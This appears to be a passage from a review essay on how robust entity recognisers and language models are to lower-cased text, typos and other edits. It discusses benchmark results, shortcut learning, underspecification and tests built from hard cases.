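In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared a small LLM, Qwen2.5-3B, with spaCy and Presidio at detecting personal information. Presidio is a Microsoft tool that uses fixed patterns for things like card numbers and spaCy for names. They wrote templates for 100 tidy texts and 560 untidy ones, which had run-on sentences, abbreviations, typos or a mixture of languages. A program then filled in made-up names, addresses and numbers. Qwen received instructions but no examples. A detection counted as correct if it had the right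 type and overlapped at all with the right words.

| | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, tidy texts | 75.5 | 81.8 | 92.1 |
| F1, all untidy texts | 69.1 | 76.2 | 84.8 |
| F1, texts with typos | 52.2 | 65.9 | 86.9 |
| Recall of persons, tidy → untidy | 96.7 → 95.1 | 96.7 → 95.1 | 73.3 → 77.7 |
| Recall of locations, tidy → untidy | 72.5 → 45.7 | 72.5 → 45.7 | 93.8 → 47.1 |

Qwen scored nearly 35 points higher than spaCy on texts with typos. Zafar and Nowaczyk suggest that it did better because its pretraining text contained many misspelt words, but they scored each system only on the entity types it fully supports. For spaCy these are persons and locations, while Qwen's score also covers email addresses, phone numbers and other items that are easier to recognise by their form. Qwen found fewer persons than spaCy in both sets, and it lost 47 points on locations, compared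 with spaCy's 27.

Some of that loss may come from how the entity types are defined. In one untidy text, Qwen included the city in the address instead of listing it separately. This counts as a mistake under the scoring rules, but removing the address would still hide the city. Qwen also gave 14 answers that the scoring program could not read.

The study is less informative about capitals than its illustrations suggest. One of them is "my name is john smith", but an actual test text quoted in the paper begins "name William Stevenson address", with the name still capitalised. If most names had been in lower case, spaCy would be unlikely to have still found 95 per cent of the people.

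### Changing the case of the whole input

*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tests LLMs on text entirely in lower case or capitals, but the task is question answering rather than named-entity recognition. It covers thirteen models, four of which also process images. The nine text models come from the Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and GPT families. All are small, with at most 20 billion parameters, and several, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, have successors.

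The researchers rewrote the input in fifteen patterns of letter case. Three applied one style to the whole input, either all capitals, all lower case or each word capitalised. The other twelve used one style for the correct answer and another for the rest of the text. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.59 per cent with the text as written, 28.10 per cent in all capitals and 29.43 per cent in all lower case.

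These changes are tiny compared with the 58 points that an ELMo recogniser lost on lower-cased news. They show that a fairly small LLM can answer questions about as well when the case of the text changes, but not that it could still find the names, because NER depends on capitals more than most tasks do. In the table of single-word edits, changing capitals affected every LLM at least three times as much in NER as in mathematics, although the two measures are not quite the same.

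Dillitzer and colleagues mainly studied attention, the weights that determine how much a transformer draws on each position in the text. They measured the average weight on the words of the correct answer in the model's last layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, putting only those words in capitals raised this weight by about 2 percentage points, and alternating capitals raised it by up to 2.8. Lower-casing everything changed it by less than 0.4. The pattern held for all seven text models that answer directly, across three kinds of tokeniser, so the cause cannot be how one vocabulary splits words.

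More attention did not always improve accuracy. Alternating capitals lowered it, by almost 14 points at worst in Llama 3.1 8B. The same model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 29.59 to 44.39 when the correct answer was in full capitals and everything else was in lower case.

That gain of nearly 15 points is no sign of robustness, because the researchers used the answer key to decide which words to capitalise. The correct option was the only one in capitals. Somebody who had noticed this could score 100 per cent without reading a single question. The model would need to follow the hint in only

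(44.39 − 29.59) / (100 − 29.59) = 0.21

or about a fifth of the questions it otherwise got wrong, to reach the higher score. A robust model would have given the same answers as before. The researchers present the experiment as a study of how case affects models, and the use of the answer key was deliberate, so this is an objection only to reading the gain as an improvement in ability.

Another of their experiments is closer to how capitals mark names. They took 500 plain sentences, picked one word in each, and asked Qwen2.5 7B which word had received its main focus. The model named the chosen word in 12.6 per cent of the original sentences. Capitalising only that word's first letter raised this to 59.6 per cent, and putting the whole word in capitals raised it to 92.6 per cent. When the whole sentence was in capitals or in lower case, the figure stayed at 10.8 or 12.8 per cent. A model's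 report on its own focus is doubtful evidence of what happens inside it, but the answers suggest that a capital matters mainly when the surrounding words lack one. This is another reason tests on single words may not predict results on whole texts.

The two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Letter case shifted attention by at most 0.23 percentage points in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 0.07 in gpt-oss-20B, and their accuracy seldom moved by more than half a point. Neither model benefited even when the right option was the only one in capitals. Dillitzer and colleagues think that the written reasoning filters out the typography. This may be why accuracy was stable, but it cannot explain the attention figures, because the team measured attention before the models wrote their first word. Something else about the two models, perhaps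 their training, must explain those figures.

### Typos in other tasks, and whether size helps

Romanou and colleagues tested larger and newer models. Their benchmark, Brittlebench, includes changes within words, such as typos and extra spaces. It also includes stray characters around the question (padding), additions such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrases. None of its eight tasks is NER.

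The table shows the percentage of accuracy lost on six sets of multiple-choice questions. For each group of edits, the researchers took the edit that reduced accuracy most on each set, then averaged those losses across the sets. The figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical typo.

| Model | Edits within words | Padding | Average of all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
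| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 4.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were the commercial models in the test, and both now have successors. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, typos alone lowered Claude's score by about 2 per cent. The team kept GPT-5's reasoning to a minimum, and it might have done better with more.

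A single edit changed the order of the models in 63 per cent of cases. That sounds dramatic, but models with nearly equal scores can change places when one of them loses a point. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers comes from the edits, and how much from some questions simply being harder. Suppose that, over all the edits, a model always gets five questions out of ten right, always gets one wrong, and gets each of the other four right half the time. Its average is 0.7, so the total variance is

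0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

The four unstable questions contribute

0.4 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10

which is 48 per cent of the total. The highest shares in the study were about half. Each model answered each version only once, so this also includes any randomness in the model's own answers.

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and found no clear relationship between size and robustness. The tests altered 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the words in each question by introducing a typo, doubling a letter or dropping a letter. Phi-4, the largest model, lost the most accuracy on a set of reasoning problems, at 9.8 per cent with typos, while Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly. On MMLU-Pro, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma models held up best. However, a small drop may reflect low initial accuracy rather than robustness,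 because a weak model has less accuracy to lose.

Within a model family, larger models are modestly more robust to small edits. In the table above, the loss from edits within words falls steadily from Qwen3 4B to 32B, and from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B. Otmakhova and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about a hundred mathematics problems. A spelling mistake changed 10 per cent of the 8B model's answers, and 2 per cent for both the 70B and the 405B. Capitals changed 11, 2 and 5 per cent respectively. Most of the benefit appeared by 70 billion parameters, well above the range that Kodavali and Singh tested.

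Differences between model families may depend more on training text than on size. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the Phi models do badly on misspelt questions because they were trained largely on synthetic text and filtered web pages, which contain few mistakes. This would fit the idea that LLMs cope with untidy writing because they were trained on a lot of it. But the Phi models differ from the others in many ways, and none of these studies compared versions of the same model trained on tidy and untidy text.

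## What the failures show about learned language models

Many researchers treat results like these as evidence about language ability in general. Their argument usually has four steps:

1. The edit leaves the correct tags unchanged.
2. The system's tags change.
3. The system therefore relied on a surface cue and not on what the sentence means.
4. Its high score on the ordinary test therefore did not measure the ability it seemed to measure.

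The two factual steps are sound for lower-casing. A recogniser trained on lower-cased news still finds most of the names, so most of the tags are recoverable, while one trained on ordinary text can lose most of its score when tested on lower-cased text. The factual steps are less certain when random strings replace the names, because a reader often cannot work out what type of entity the original name referred to. The two conclusions are open to dispute even for lower-casing.

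### Capitals as real evidence

A recogniser trained on English news correctly learns to treat capitals as a sign of a name. In *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, discarding case lowered performance on ordinary text by about three points. Calling capitals a "surface cue" makes it seem a mistake to rely on them, when the statistics support doing so.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to decide when reliance on a cue is a fault. They define two probabilities for a feature of a text, such as a word:

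PN = the probability that the label would change if the feature were replaced, in examples that have both the feature and the label

PS = the probability that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither

Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious if its probability of sufficiency (PS) is low, but they treat spurious features differently depending on their probability of necessity (PN). In a sentence that praises Spielberg's new film as brilliant, another director's name would leave the review just as positive, so the name is irrelevant and a system should ignore it. The "not" in "The differential will not grow" doesn't settle on its own whether the sentence contradicts an earlier one, but nobody could tell without it. Even a perfect reader has to use that word, so a system is at fault only if it uses the word and neglects the rest.

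By these definitions, capitals are mostly irrelevant, because "Baghdad" is still a location in lower case and "official" does not become a name when capitalised. Pairs like "Will may resign" and "Will May resign" are rare exceptions. But a recogniser that ignored capitals would still lose those three points, so low values of PN and PS do not show that a cue is useless.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, explains how a feature can carry information about a label even if changing the feature wouldn't change the label. Suppose that reviewers mostly like pizza and dislike sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, although changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" would not make the sentence any less positive. Eisenstein warns that such correlations often fail on new kinds of text, because how often things occur together varies more between kinds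 of text than the meanings of words do. Capitals fit this description. Writers of tweets often drop them, but "flew to" means the same in a tweet as in a news report.

Unlike most words, capitals are also a result of the label, since a writer capitalises a word because it is a name. Removing the capitals therefore doesn't change which words are names. Capitals are still useful evidence that a word is a name, but in text that has been lowercased, a missing capital is not evidence that a word isn't one.

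Recognisers trained only on cased text make this kind of mistake when a text has no capitals at all. A reader would notice the missing capitals at once, and a recogniser can reasonably be expected to detect them too, since the same design did well on both kinds of text after mixed-case training. But the mistake doesn't show that the original recogniser made no use of the sentence's meaning. In the earlier calculation with invented odds, the recogniser gave the context its full weight and still missed the name because the small letter counted for more. A changed answer shows only that the altered cue was strong enough to change the result. Researchers have to vary the context itself to find out how much it contributed.

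### Whether the fault lies in the data

Case augmentation recovered most of the lost performance without any change to the network's design, so the training data is a plausible cause of the failures. If so, they reflect what a recogniser learns from 200,000 words of tidy news rather than a limit of the network itself.

One reply is that each repair covers only the changes its developer foresaw. Training on lower-cased copies exposes a recogniser to missing capitals, but not to unfamiliar names or to familiar names in unexpected roles. Ghaddar and colleagues go further and argue that name regularity bias is a modelling fault. Their NRB test uses sentences whose context contradicts the name's usual type. Neither a larger BERT nor training on OntoNotes, which they describe as four times the size of CoNLL-2003, improved results on this test. Their changes to the training procedure did, by about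 the same amount with either dataset.

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that each set their own weights on the words of a sentence. After ordinary fine-tuning, almost all the heads in BERT-large's last two layers put their highest weight on the name itself. Fewer of them did after the changes to training.

This is good evidence that more tagged news would not cure the bias, but much weaker evidence that data and size do not matter. OntoNotes also consists largely of news, where the name and its context nearly always agree, so four times as much of it does little to train a network to use the context. Pretraining data made a great difference, since a BERT with random starting weights did no better on NRB than the LSTM systems. A version of BERT-base cut down to four layers scored only 52, so size mattered up to a point. One of the methods that worked changed the training data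 by adding copies of sentences with the names masked.

These failures probably can't be blamed on the data alone or the model alone. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists four things that together determine which rule a network learns: its architecture, its training data, the loss function that scores its answers during training, and the method that adjusts its weights. A developer may be able to correct a fault by changing any of these, so the success of case augmentation shows that the fault is easy to repair, but not that the data alone caused it.

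### Shortcut learning and underspecification

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the positions changed. It had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. Either rule gave the right answer on every training picture, so nothing in those pictures favoured shape over position.

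The sentences in the standard CoNLL-2003 test come from the same news agency as the training text and follow the same conventions, so a recogniser that relies heavily on capitals can still do well. Geirhos and colleagues say that the usual loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works. For a recogniser, this would mean that once capitals settle most tags, little error remains to make the network learn the weaker clues in the context.

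If this account is right, recognisers should fail when an edit breaks the link between the cue and the label, and training on more text of the same kind should not help, while training on text without the link should. The results for lower-casing and for NRB broadly agree with these predictions. But capitals are a less clear-cut shortcut than position in the star pictures, because a competent reader uses them too. Geirhos and colleagues accept that it is "in the eye of the beholder" which rule counts as the intended one.

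*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models may behave very differently in use, though developers tend to treat them as interchangeable. One experiment tested 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT on MNLI, in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies scored within a point of each other on the standard test, but their scores differed more on stress tests, including one with misspelt words.

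The paper separates this from structural failure, where every model that the procedure produces has the same fault because the fault helps it fit the training data. For NER, the experiment suggested earlier, training the same recogniser ten times, could distinguish the two. If the dependence on capitals is structural, all ten should lose much of their accuracy on lower-cased text. If it is due to underspecification, only some should, even though all ten score about the same on ordinary news.

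The published results give some support to both a structural explanation and underspecification. Two teams' ELMo recognisers fell to almost the same score on lower-cased CoNLL-2003, which looks structural. The three BiLSTM-CRFs without ELMo ended up as much as 81 points apart, which looks like underspecification, but they were separate implementations, not repeated runs of one system. Ghaddar and colleagues trained each of their own recognisers five times but published only the averages.

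The answer would affect what a developer should do. If the runs differ widely, it may be enough to train several recognisers and keep the one that does best on lower-cased text. Ghaddar and colleagues suggest a related use for NRB, as an extra validation set alongside the usual one. If every run fails on lower-cased text, selecting among them won't help, and the training itself has to change.

### Tests made of hard cases

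Some of the lowest scores come from sentences that researchers chose because a system failed on them. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability. If a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero, and similar models will also do badly on that test. Careful human annotators sometimes disagree with the majority on matters of judgement, and an annotator tested only on those disagreements would also score zero.

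This objection applies to RockNER and NRB, whose makers kept items that had defeated a recogniser. A rough calculation shows how much it matters for NRB. The 5,275 sentences are about 1.2 per cent of the 440,000 occurrences of ambiguous names that the team collected, and BERT-large got about 24.5 per cent of them wrong. If it made no other mistakes, its errors would affect

0.012 × 0.245 = 0.003

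or about 0.3 per cent of those occurrences. The true figure must be higher, because BERT-large surely also fails on some sentences that the selection left out. Still, a score of 75.5 on NRB is compatible with a low rate of error in everyday use.

Joshi and colleagues show that two tests of the same fault can give very different results. Models trained on MNLI tend to predict that one sentence follows from another when the two share most of their words. HANS, a test built to expose this tendency, contains pairs that share their words although the second sentence does not follow from the first. RoBERTa-large labelled 56.2 per cent of these pairs correctly, compared with 93.6 per cent of MNLI pairs with a similarly high overlap. HANS also tests constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive, so unfamiliar grammar explains part of the lower score.

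The objection does not apply to the lower-cased test sets, because they contain every sentence of the original test and nobody chose them by looking at a model's errors. It mostly does not apply to entity switching either, since the names came from lists for each country. For these tests, the remaining question is how often such text occurs in use. Text without capitals may never appear in the edited news that one company processes but may make up all the aviation records that another handles.

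Hard cases can support a claim about ability even if they are rare. A system that labels Obama a person in a sentence about a city in a Japanese prefecture has failed to use information in the sentence. But the tests cannot support a claim that most systems fail widely. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests on which most current models struggle. Such tests are sensible for finding faults, but they will produce low scores whatever the general state of the field.

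### What people can do with context alone

Agarwal and colleagues found that context often isn't enough to identify a word's type, which also weakens the claim that recognisers fail to understand context. When they hid a word that their context-only recogniser had got wrong, people could name its type in only 23.5 per cent of cases. A system that relies on the name may therefore be doing what a sensible reader would do.

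Agarwal and colleagues draw a more demanding conclusion. They suggest that a system should rely on the context when it determines the entity's type, and recognise when it does not. In their view, the difficulty lies in combining the two kinds of evidence. They tested this with an oracle, a hypothetical procedure that picks the right answer whenever at least one of several systems gives it.

| Systems available to the oracle | Best single system, CoNLL-2003 | Oracle, CoNLL-2003 | Best single system, Wikipedia | Oracle, Wikipedia |
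|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-only BiLSTM-CRF and context-only BERT | 59.8 | 83.7 | 52.2 | 79.0 |
| Full, word-only and context-only BERT | 92.5 | 96.5 | 75.2 | 90.1 |

The two context-only systems evidently make different mistakes, and together they cover far more names than either alone. On Wikipedia text, where fewer of the names are familiar from training, the oracle beat the full BERT by 15 points. This suggests the sentences contain useful evidence that the full system does not use.

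The oracle's score overstates what the systems can do, though. If a context fits both a person and an organisation, and one system guesses person while the other guesses organisation, the oracle is always right even though neither system could have known the answer. Some of the gain is therefore luck that no real system could reproduce. NRB is stronger evidence because it includes only sentences in which the nearby words determine the type, and BERT-large still got about a quarter of them wrong.

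### When a stable score comes from a shortcut

Although a large drop in score after an edit suggests that a model relies on a shortcut, a stable score is not enough to show understanding, because the edit may have left the shortcut intact. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by seeing fine differences in colour. This surprised the researchers because rats see colour poorly. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, so they would have done just as well under different lighting, and that would not have been evidence of good eyesight.

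Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested the same kind of inference on eight large language models and several fine-tuned encoders. They took sentence pairs, as in MNLI, and deleted words that a reader needs, such as every noun. These edits do not preserve the label in the sense used earlier. In previous work with the same edits, people found many of the edited pairs difficult or impossible to label, so a model that keeps its score must be getting the answers in some other way.

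They measured the share of its above-chance performance that each model kept:

R = 100 × (score after the edit − chance) / (score before the edit − chance)

OLMo 3 32B, an open model, scored 89.3 per cent on intact MNLI items, where chance is 33.3 per cent because there are three possible labels. Without nouns, it kept 70 per cent of its above-chance accuracy (R = 70), so it still scored about 72.5 per cent. On ANLI, a similar dataset whose writers set out to fool strong models, its R was only 19.

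This could be memorisation, because MNLI is old and widely copied and the models may have seen its items in pretraining. It could also come from cues in the wording, because the workers who wrote the sentences often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "not" or "never", which remains when the nouns are removed. A simple classifier that sees only the second sentence of each pair gets 54.3 per cent of MNLI right.

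To separate these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026, too late to be in any of the models' training data. Two other language models wrote most of the second sentences, and volunteers checked the labels. Of the items, 168 followed MNLI's style, 148 avoided the best-known cues, and the rest paired different versions of sentences from Wikipedia articles. The table gives R without nouns for RoBERTa and six of the language models.

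| System | MNLI | ANLI | New items, MNLI style | New items, without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

All eight language models kept more of their performance on new items in MNLI's style than on items without that style's cues, which memory cannot explain. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models tested this way, with an R of 42 to 59 in MNLI's style and 62 to 74 without the cues. They also found no sign that models did better on MNLI and ANLI items whose text appears in OLMo's pretraining data. Seven of the 80 comparisons gave a reliable difference, some in each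 direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that a stable score on a familiar benchmark reflects shortcuts in the dataset and is better evidence about the benchmark than about the model. The evidence for this is good, though it rests on few items. The agreement among eight models is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all answered the same questions and the items without cues also had longer second sentences. The reversal is more convincing, because a general difference in difficulty would not change direction when different words are removed. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much of its score on ANLI as on MNLI, but the team tested it on only 400 items from each dataset.

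A good score on an NER robustness test can also have more than one explanation. In the RockNER experiments, RoBERTa-CRF lost only five points when a program replaced words around the names. The model may have interpreted the altered contexts correctly, or it may have barely used them. A lookup table of names would lose nothing, because it ignores context. Similarly, a language model that tagged lower-cased CoNLL-2003 perfectly might be using context well, or it might have learned in training that Baghdad is a city, or memorized the test set, which has been public since 2003. Testing it on lower-cased news published after its training, with invented names in clear contexts, would help distinguish these explanations.

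The same study shows that a large drop in performance can also overstate what a model has lost. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 per cent of MNLI items, and its raw answers retained only 22 per cent of its above-chance performance. Correcting for its general preference, by subtracting each answer's average score over all items, raised that figure to 49 per cent. Much of the apparent loss was therefore a shift towards one answer, and the model's scores still contained information that separates the items.

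A recogniser that stops marking names in lower-cased text may have a similar problem. In the calculation with invented odds, the small letter divided the odds of a name by 19 for every word. Multiplying all the odds by 19 would restore the odds based on context alone. Real networks do not combine clues so neatly, but the correction would be easy to try because it needs no retraining. If it recovered most of the lost names, a score near zero without the correction would be very weak evidence of how well the recogniser had learned to use context.

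### From narrow taggers to general language models

The most dramatic failures in NER occurred in systems trained on one kind of text, most of them designed before 2019. Bowman describes how researchers apply such results to later systems. For example, Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that text added automatically to a reading-comprehension test could fool the best systems of the time. One system's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 on the ordinary test and 69 on the altered one, yet papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. From one 2021 conference, Bowman also sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained models, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019.

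The BiLSTM-CRF's score of 0.4 on lower-cased news could be misused in the same way. Within a few years, the move from LSTM systems to fine-tuned BERT roughly doubled the best score on NRB without new tagged sentences, so the earlier scores were not a limit on learned models.

There are also reasons to expect some of the lesson to carry over to language models, since they too learn from correlations in text. Geirhos and colleagues argue that very large datasets still contain plenty of shortcuts. The results of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis support this argument, as language models with no task-specific training showed the same contrast between MNLI and ANLI as a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Size made little difference, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 kept 68 per cent on MNLI without nouns and the 32-billion version kept 70. The newer models in Brittlebench also still lost some accuracy after small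 edits.

But relying on a cue is weaker evidence of lacking the ability for these models than it was for the taggers. The eight language models got between 93 and 98 per cent right on the new items, which had all their words in place but lacked the known cues. The models used cues when they were available but could mostly do without them. The items were fairly easy and may contain cues that nobody has identified. Even so, a model can take a shortcut on one test and still be able to solve the problem properly, and an ordinary score on that test cannot show whether it is able to.
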